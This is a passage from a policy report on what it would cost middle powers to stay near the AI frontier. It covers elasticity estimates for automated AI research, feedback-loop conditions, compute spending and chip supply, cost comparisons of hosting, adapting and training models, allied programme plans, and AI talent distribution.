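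A more hopeful explanation for the same figures is that the leading companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they looked for such methods. They were buying more chips every year and had little reason to search for methods that helped only small models. A middle power could set its automated researchers to work on that neglected problem. Nobody knows how much there is to find, but experiments on small models need little computing power, and the country would not be competing directly with companies that have fifty times its resources.

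### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would limit automated research. Some argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design sharper tests, and try things on small models before large ones. Others argue that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so somebody eventually has to run the large experiment.

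Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies raised compute per researcher by more than 1% for each 1% fall in its relative price, the two inputs were good substitutes. On this test the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute.

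The paper then replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The price of each experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

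Neither number deserves much weight. The study has 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and its headcounts mix researchers with other staff. The weakest part is the split between research and training compute. Whitfill and Wu took it from one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. That is close to the opposite split, though the two sources may define training differently.

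The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic offers some indirect evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labour would double the pace of overall progress. Effective compute grows partly because companies buy more chips, which AI does not speed up in the short run. Software efficiency must therefore grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ = 1, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The required increase rises as the easy ideas run out, so she guesses that it is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

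METR's central estimate is a 2-times speed-up in overall progress, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That is hard to square with a severe compute bottleneck, because at σ = 0.5 even unlimited labour would only double research effort and speed up overall progress by about 1.5 times. But the evidence is not strong enough to settle the dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, a speed-up that would be possible even at σ = 0.5 with about nine times the labour. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

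A company could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is high, a middle power should put a large share of its chips into running automated researchers, but if it is low, most of the chips should go to experiments.

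### When does progress start to feed itself?

So far, research effort has grown because developers hired people and bought chips. Automated research adds a loop in which better software lets each chip run more automated researchers, which then improve the software further. Whitfill and Wu write the total labour supply as human researchers plus A × K_inf / c, where K_inf is inference compute and c is the computing power each automated researcher needs.

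Whether the loop can sustain itself, with no new chips or staff, depends on both the elasticity and λ/β:

- If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of research effort then more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough new labour for the next doubling.
- If σ equals 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, λ/β must be greater than 2, because half of the research effort depends on experiment compute that isn't growing.
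- If σ is below 1, experiments hold everything back. Growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is on the boundary of the most favourable case. Tadepalli lists other central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. A 2025 Forethought report by Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. With any of these estimates, acceleration is possible but not guaranteed if labour can replace experiments.

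Tadepalli adds a second condition. AI must take on more kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. The length of the METR tasks that AI can complete has been rising at a rate that suggests this condition is probably met, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The calculation also ignores any shortage of compute for experiments, so it covers only one side of the dispute.

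In this version of the growth model, a country with few chips stops gaining sooner from AI that can do more kinds of task, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Suppose a country's chips supply as much automated labour as its human researchers do. Once AI can do half of all research tasks, the country's research capacity is twice what its researchers could achieve alone, and automating more kinds of task doesn't raise it further. A leader with the same number of researchers and fifty times the chips keeps gaining until AI can do 98% of the tasks, when its capacity is 51 times what its researchers could achieve alone. AI that does the same tasks better would still help both countries, because Tadepalli counts that as an improvement in efficiency.

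The feedback loop would also put an isolated country at a much greater disadvantage than steady growth would. A country with a fiftieth of the chips would take fifty times as long to go through the same acceleration if labour can replace experiments, λ is 1, λ/β is greater than 1, the number of chips stays fixed, and human researchers are left out. If λ were 0.5, it would take about seven times as long. Buying chips would shorten the wait, but the 3.6-year lag applies only while progress is steady.

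### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Growth in headcount and chip supply is reasonably well documented, but most of the numbers for automated research itself are guesses. The table draws mainly on the survey of evidence by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Quantity | Best available figure | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | 3.3 times a year worldwide | Measured for all AI chips together |
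| Growth of research staff | 2 to 3 times a year | Measured, but for all staff |
| Growth of software efficiency | 3 times a year, with estimates up to 10 | Inferred from models, with poor data since 2024 |
| λ/β | about 1 | Calculated from uncertain growth rates |
| Effect of effective compute on capability | about 15 points on Epoch's index for each tenfold increase | Fitted to released models |
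| Elasticity between labour and experiments | between 0 and 2.6 | Unknown in practice |
| Share of research spending on automated researchers | none | No public data |
| Effect of a better model on research effort | at most 9% per point on Epoch's index | Based on staff surveys |

The growth rate of software efficiency deserves the most attention. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together.

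The last row of the table concerns whether the loop is already running by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI, which comes to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. But they expect the effect to be growing, and the newer reports of a twelvefold speed-up suggest that it has grown.

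The share of computing power that goes to automated researchers also seems to be growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not say what the share was, so outsiders can't tell whether it is now large.

### Does a three-month lag stay small?

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to the ninefold rate in the growth model, the leading model has 1.8 times as much of it as a model three months behind. That is a gap of about 4 points on Epoch's index. If progress is twice as fast, the same three-month lag means a factor of 3.2 and a gap of about 8 points. At ten times the original pace, the factor is about 316.

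That last gap would be about 37 points, more than twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship between compute and the index might break down well before then. But a country with a three-month-old model would be using one the leader considered obsolete, even though the lag in months had not changed.

The lag would also have to stay at three months, which requires the developers of open models to speed up as much as the leaders do. If the leaders go twice as fast and the open developers keep their old pace, the lag grows by six months every year. If the leaders go ten times as fast, it grows by almost eleven months every year.

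Open developers have already kept up with one acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model, was only 130 days behind the frontier at launch. But reasoning was a method that other developers could work out how to copy. An acceleration driven by large numbers of automated researchers would be harder to copy without the chips to run them.

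The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects such an acceleration soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

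The group used several methods to estimate the date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's own detailed model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times today. They derived the 1.7 figure from METR's report, which influenced the forecast more than any other source.

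Much of the forecast depends on one company's data, most of which the public can't see. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group could not establish why its model had been wrong, and says it published quickly and may have made errors. The new forecast is one informed view of the timing, from a group that has long expected rapid progress. If it is right, middle powers have very little time. Leicht's $500 billion estimate for a frontier programme was based on four years of spending, and the leaders' pace would change in the first year.

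The acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check, then slows down when it reaches the parts that are not. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. A leader who reached such limits would slow down, and countries a few months behind would reach the same limits soon afterwards. The gap would have been large for a year or two, and its effect would depend on how the leader had used its advantage during that time.

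## What would it cost to stay near the frontier, alone or together?

A leading AI company now spends $40 billion to $50 billion a year on computing power. A government can run a downloaded model for less than 1% of that. Spending an amount in between is harder to justify, because a country can spend a billion dollars a year on its own model and still end up with something worse than one it could download for free.

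### What do the leading companies spend?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing a little more slowly, tripling each year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

The companies have also committed to years of future spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and that the company must pay 70% of that even if it never uses the capacity. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the chip contracts at $800 billion. Either figure, for one company's computing alone, exceeds the $500 billion that *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates for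 an entire allied programme.

A middle power would not have to match all of this spending, because some of it pays for serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and the other half for research and training. According to Downing, serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

Most R&D compute spending goes to experiments, and only about a tenth of OpenAI's went to final training runs in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. A ministry that budgets for the advertised cost of a training run would therefore need four to ten times that amount to develop the model.

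Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has also risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. After four years at that rate, a fixed budget that pays for one frontier run today would pay for about 3% of one.

### Who controls the world's chips?

About 78% of the computing power in known AI clusters is in the United States, 11% is in China, and the remaining 12% or so is in all other countries, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. These figures are rough because they cover only 482 clusters with known locations and performance.

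A country can host AI chips without owning them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them builds a data centre in France, the chips count towards France's share when computing power is measured by location, but the company decides who may rent them.

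The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer had available in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Together the five had about 6.1 million, or a little under 40% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide.

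If the 12% share held for all 16 million chips, countries outside the United States and China would together host about 1.9 million. That is only slightly more than OpenAI alone used, and the owners already use those chips for other things.

A government can direct even less. It can reassign its own supercomputers and reserve capacity in a private data centre by contract or by law, but it can't simply order a foreign cloud company to train a national model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. It concludes that smaller states can realistically control how and where they run models, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

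### Why can't a rich country just buy more?

Chips are scarce. Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC makes the newest AI chips on a production process called N3. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an industry analysis in which AI chips took 9% of N3 output in 2025 and were expected to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

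Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and with the three main memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A newcomer can't obtain the same terms quickly, even with cash. The shortage also affects countries that only want to rent GPUs. The hourly price rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

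Electricity is the next obstacle, and the wait for a grid connection matters more than the price of power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht's allied programme would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, so a year's delay would cost it $25 billion to $30 billion if losses grew in proportion. However, a state project with few customers would lose research time rather than revenue.

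Installing the chips is fairly quick. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut installation time from about three months to weeks. Permits, construction and grid connections take much longer. The European Union announced its plan for AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) in February 2025 and opened the tender in July 2026, and the first centres should start operating around mid-2028. Governments can move faster in a crisis. Leicht points to Germany, which built liquefied gas terminals within ten months after its energy shock in 2022.

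Even a country with its own building and power plant would depend on American chip designs. The main alternative is the Chinese company Huawei, which will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Japan's Noetra project, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, would own its cluster but remain exposed to American law, as Brookings points out.

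### How do the four options compare?

*Hosting an open model.* Leicht budgets $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, or $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centres and a premium for inexperienced builders. One copy of Kimi K3 fits on eight such chips, so buying and housing the hardware would cost up to $800,000. A hundred copies, each serving many officials at once, would cost $73 million to $80 million. Electricity for the hundred copies would add only about $1.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

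*Adapting a model.* Renting chips for the OpenRSI sample task, which takes 20,864 H100-hours, costs about $40,000 to $80,000. This estimate starts from the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip and adds the 2026 price rise. A hundred such runs cost $4 million to $8 million. If used for nothing else, the 800 chips in the hosting example could complete all hundred in under four months, even at H100 speed. Training a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost more per run.

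The best evidence on the cost of training a sub-frontier model from scratch comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending on research computing. In a year that ended in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. If the cost of keeping the same position has since grown 2.4 times a year, it would now be roughly $600 million to $1.1 billion.

A government might pay more than these companies did. Z.ai's figure covers rented computing but not the hardware the company owns. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A government that couldn't or wouldn't do this would have to produce more of its own training data.

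Anthropic's and OpenAI's current spending shows roughly how much it costs to run a frontier programme, although a programme without their customers could spend less on serving users.

| Option | Approximate cost of computing | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting 100 copies of an open model | $73–80 million to set up | Staff, security, replacement chips |
| Adapting an open model, 100 runs | $4–8 million | Staff, data, larger models |
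| Training a sub-frontier model | $0.6–1.1 billion a year | Staff, data from stronger models |
| Running a frontier programme | $40–50 billion a year, and rising | Staff, political costs |

The first three rows rest on rough assumptions, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the differences between them are much larger than that. Hosting and adapting a model together cost about 0.2% of what a frontier company spends on computing in a year, and most middle powers could pay for both from an ordinary ministry budget.

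Training a sub-frontier model costs about ten times as much as hosting and adapting an existing one, and the result would probably be worse than the best model available to download for free. Brookings similarly argues that Chinese open models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

### Could allies buy their way to the frontier?

Leicht has worked out the most detailed plan for an allied frontier developer, with a budget covering four years. He warns that his chip figures "might be off by a lot" but trusts their order of magnitude.

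| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea too, but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington. Members would commit most of their money in advance and could not take it back if they left.

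The developer would work like a private company. About seven founders, chosen for their research judgement and ability to build an organisation, would run it without day-to-day interference from governments. Each country would appoint a senior politician as its link to the project. The company would absorb useful teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but would not build on their structures, because neither has reached the frontier. Governments would carry the early risk and own the shares, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

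Staff would cost $65 billion because most of them would come from the leading American companies, bringing their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. The 3,000 ordinary technical staff alone would cost $40 billion, or about $3.3 million per person per year, because the project couldn't offer them shares that might soon be very valuable.

The plan has no business case. Leicht told Reed (2026) that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, because nobody can say where the project would sell its model. Even a frontier model would keep its lead for only about three months, and the American companies already have the customers. Governments would have to be the first buyers and might have to push their own industries to use it, which would hurt those industries if the model was worse than the alternatives.

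The United States could also stop the project by refusing export licences for chips or pressing American companies to withhold their coding agents. It could impose tariffs on unrelated goods or cut back intelligence sharing, which matters a great deal to Europe while it supports Ukraine. Or it could offer one member a private deal good enough to make it leave. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the chip sales, because it likes to have many customers, and that a threat to withhold chipmaking equipment would deter an embargo. He still concludes of the project that "none of this will happen".

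Leicht's timetable also looks optimistic. He expects a frontier model within about two years of launch if things go well. But forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which is the allied project's total after four years. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits. If that meant 12 gigawatts and half went to research, OpenAI would have as much research capacity in 2027 as the finished allied project. A project that started in 2027 and installed its last chips in 2031 would reach that capacity four years after OpenAI.

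But the American companies may not be able to keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. World spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain the old pace. A slowdown around 2030 would make a late project more useful, but until then the same two companies would be buying most of the chips the project needed.

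### What if they pool less?

Brookings proposes that middle powers share only what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres, energy investment, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications and language work. Together they would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other settings where buyers care who operates the system, because they could not hope to compete with American companies on general models or with Chinese companies on robot prices.

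Brookings estimates that staying near the frontier would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Through its tender, the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven gigafactories and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors. A larger joint fund would face the requirement that all member states agree on the EU budget.

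Brookings proposes using money that governments already spend. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1% of that to shared AI systems would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Companies could borrow against such orders, as Airbus did with its first ones. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had no such orders and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

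The two plans differ most in what happens if they fall short. Leicht argues that if an allied developer misses the frontier, it is not worth having as protection against a cutoff. Under the Brookings plan, even a half-finished programme would leave its members with data centres and working industrial systems. The plan would also provoke Washington less, though Brookings still expects Washington to threaten licence conditions on chips and use its security relationships to discourage members.

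Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose a smaller project, a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. It is meant to keep the market competitive, because cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge. They call this "probably affordable" and point out that private AI investment in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025. That comparison makes the project look cheaper than it is, because the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding.

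Leicht objects that such a follower is useless whether or not the United States restricts access to its best models. If it does, the follower can no longer study them and falls behind. If it doesn't, importing them is better and cheaper. This objection leaves out intermediate cases, such as a few weeks without access or a sharp rise in prices, when a model one tier behind would be valuable. But a stored copy of a Chinese or American open model would serve the same purpose for a tiny fraction of the cost. The shared follower is worth its price mainly as insurance against the end of open releases and against security flaws in models that others trained.

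All of these plans need a coalition that holds together under American pressure. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests testing this first by having the members negotiate jointly for access to American models, with their positions in the chip supply chain as leverage. If the coalition broke up, the members would find out before spending $500 billion.

### How much would automated research save?

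If open models replaced every employee, Leicht's budget would fall by $65 billion, or about 13%. The real saving would be much smaller, because current models are weakest at the judgement he would hire the founders and senior researchers for. Replacing half of the 3,000 technical staff would save about $20 billion, or 4% of the budget.

The automated replacements would cost little. At Leicht's prices, chips and housing for 1,500 copies of Kimi K3 would total at most $1.2 billion. But one copy is unlikely to match one poached engineer, and extra copies would need more chips for experiments.

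Existing companies have a similar cost structure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. That leaves at most 30% for staff and everything else.

A larger saving would have to come from the experiments. A follower already knows what is possible and often roughly how the leader did it, so it might skip many of the leader's failed attempts. If final training runs take a tenth of the research computing, halving the number of experiments would save 45% of it. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in company accounts. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as expected of a follower that needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Automated researchers could help a follower most by rebuilding known methods with fewer attempts, but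 even leading closed models couldn't do this reliably in Epoch AI's tests. A country chasing the frontier would also have to use any saving to run more experiments.

A good enough open coding agent would also save the $3 billion that Leicht budgets for foreign ones, but that is less than 1% of the total.

Waiting for better open models before starting would cost more than it saved. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost of the project, which is more than its entire payroll.

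## Can automated researchers make up for a shortage of experts?

Automated researchers can largely make up for a shortage of engineers, but not for a shortage of people who have built a frontier model. A downloaded model can write code and produce training data, but it can't supply the methods that leading companies keep secret, and it is poor at choosing which research is worth doing. Many middle powers have thousands of AI researchers, but few have worked on a frontier model.

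### Where do AI researchers train and work?

China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. Half the researchers who presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that most graduates in China now stay there. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field.

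For other countries, Stanford HAI uses a count of people with visible AI work, such as papers, datasets and models. It reports migration as a monthly average, converted to a yearly total in the table.

| Country | Identified AI researchers, 2025 | Arrivals minus departures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 |
| Britain | 34,370 | +62 |
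| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 |

Migration now changes these totals very little. Even India lost only 0.4% of its researchers, although that could still hurt if the best people left. The net gain of the United States fell from about 325 people a month at its 2022 peak to 26 a month in 2025. BCG concludes that the United States is no longer extending its lead in AI talent, and interface's *Talent in, talent out* finds that Germany, Finland and Switzerland are getting better at keeping the people they train.

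The totals overstate how many people could work on a frontier model. Many of those counted work on medical AI, image processing or general software, and a fifth of those in South Korea specialise in hardware and connected devices. The 3,000 ordinary technical staff in Leicht's plan would equal 16% of France's identified researchers, half of South Korea's and nearly all of the UAE's.

The number of researchers a country has is also a poor guide to its results. South Korea produced five of the AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China. France, with about three times as many identified researchers as South Korea, and Britain, with about six times as many, produced one each. The researcher count may miss Korean engineers who publish little, but money and organisation probably matter too.

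A country can also host experts without controlling what they do. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a British company that Google bought for around $500 million in 2014. A steady stream of researchers then moved to the United States or left British universities for industry.

### Which kinds of expertise come with a download?

A research leader decides which problems to spend scarce chips on and when to abandon one. Models are getting better at the narrower job of choosing experiments within a set task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human expert on each task. But models did badly when Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. gave them whole projects.

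*An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites several benchmarks on which AI agents made superficial speed improvements but missed new algorithms. It contrasts these improvements with ideas such as one from November 2024, which borrowed a pattern from a 2015 computer-vision network. The idea cut a small language model's training time from 7.8 minutes to 7.2, and later records built on it.

A country that is catching up needs less judgement about which research directions to pursue, because the leaders have already shown which ones work. For example, a country that wants a medical model in its own language needs people who understand its hospitals more than it needs people who can invent algorithms.

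*Running very large training jobs.* Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training can take more than 100 days. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure every four or five hours, or about 550 during a 100-day run. Engineers have to notice each failure, restart training from a saved copy, and work out whether a bad result comes from a broken chip or a bad method.

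A downloaded model can write much of the software for this and monitor the logs. But it has probably had little to learn from, because companies publish few details of their largest runs. A mistake can also waste weeks of computing on the whole cluster. Switzerland's *Apertus 1.5* comes with its training code, which gives others a tested starting point, but such releases are rare. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI found four with open-source training code and 80 with none. A country that only adapts existing models can largely avoid this problem, because its training runs are much smaller.

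A downloaded model helps most with building data and training environments. It can write exercises, generate examples and build simulated tasks for training another model. However, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that generated text can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. Generated text alone has shown promise for small models, narrow tasks and languages with little written material. Much of what national programmes want to do falls into these categories.

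Careful data selection can also save a lot of computing power. Stanford HAI credits it for the performance of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters.

Downloading an open model doesn't give a country customers to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that progress increasingly depends on seeing how people use coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex in their jobs, and expects this to favour closed companies. A government that ran an open model across its ministries could collect similar data, but from far fewer people.

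Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest how much the leading AI companies value their unpublished know-how. Anthropic let METR see data on pretraining, the computing power used for each kind of training, and the performance of unreleased models, but did not let it publish most of the key evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis could help a middle power decide whether to spend money on chips or on people.

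In the growth model, access to all the leader's methods shortened the lag by 1.8 years for an isolated country with a fiftieth of the leader's computing power. Some of those methods are already public, so access to the secret ones must shorten it by less than that.

A country can use a downloaded model without learning its developer's know-how, because the weights already contain the result of the developer's methods. But that know-how matters a great deal when the country tries to build the next model. People who have worked at a leading company have some of it, which is why Leicht's plan allots so much money to hiring them.

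### What have the leading companies gained from automation?

Google DeepMind has the experts, chips and private methods that a middle power lacks, so its experience shows how much automation adds when a lab already has them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Engineers working with AI agents completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

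But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that all this code had not made AI research significantly faster from end to end. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

For a country with few engineers, the significance of the 88% figure depends on how long a person spends on each change. If those changes take as long as before and the other 12% take no human time, a team can make only 14% more changes. If AI instead cuts the human time on the 88% to a quarter, the same team can make four and a half times as many changes as before. In both cases, the number of people who can steer the work limits how much gets done.

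Google saw no speed-up, but a country with few experts could gain more from automated researchers, because DeepMind already had plenty of engineers. In the growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.8 in a laboratory whose labour and experiment compute are in balance, but by 5.5 in one with the same chips and a tenth of the people. The larger gain assumes that the automated researchers are as good as the missing experts, and only a country with more chips than its people can use would benefit.

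In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

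The two statements are compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so AI could be doing a growing share of the work while overall progress stays on its old trend. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, which the October report could not fully take into account. The newspaper interview was partly a chance to promote the company, unlike the safety report, which was meant to assess risk.

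The October finding implies that a country can't expect automated coding alone to speed up its research much unless engineering was the bottleneck. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the leaders now need AI's help to keep up their current pace, and a country without that help would fall further behind. But he was describing tools used by some of the world's most experienced researchers.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure drops when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

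So expert teams with the strongest models may now be getting a real speed-up. But none of these figures measures what a small, inexperienced team would achieve with the same tools, and most middle powers would be relying on such teams.

### How did Chinese companies stay close with fewer chips?

Chinese open-weight developers are the closest precedent for catching up with less computing power. Interconnects describes it as surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead of open ones from mid-2025 to mid-2026, given how much more computing power their makers had. It attributes this to the open developers having plenty of talent and enough computing power.

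China's AI talent came largely from Chinese universities. A team educated entirely in China built the DeepSeek model that startled American companies in January 2025, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*. American AI had long drawn on the same universities. Studies cited by the Carnegie Endowment found that, in top research papers, authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as authors from the United States.

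Chinese universities also build research software. *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026) reports that Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine led the ResearchClawBench ranking in July 2026, ahead of Claude Code. The benchmark, created by a Shanghai laboratory, compares an agent's findings with those in papers by human researchers. Reaching known results is useful to a country trying to catch up, but the Qiushi Engine can't yet make new discoveries reliably.

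Chinese companies added to their own chips by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which US rules now restrict. They also distilled stronger American models. How much this contributed is disputed.

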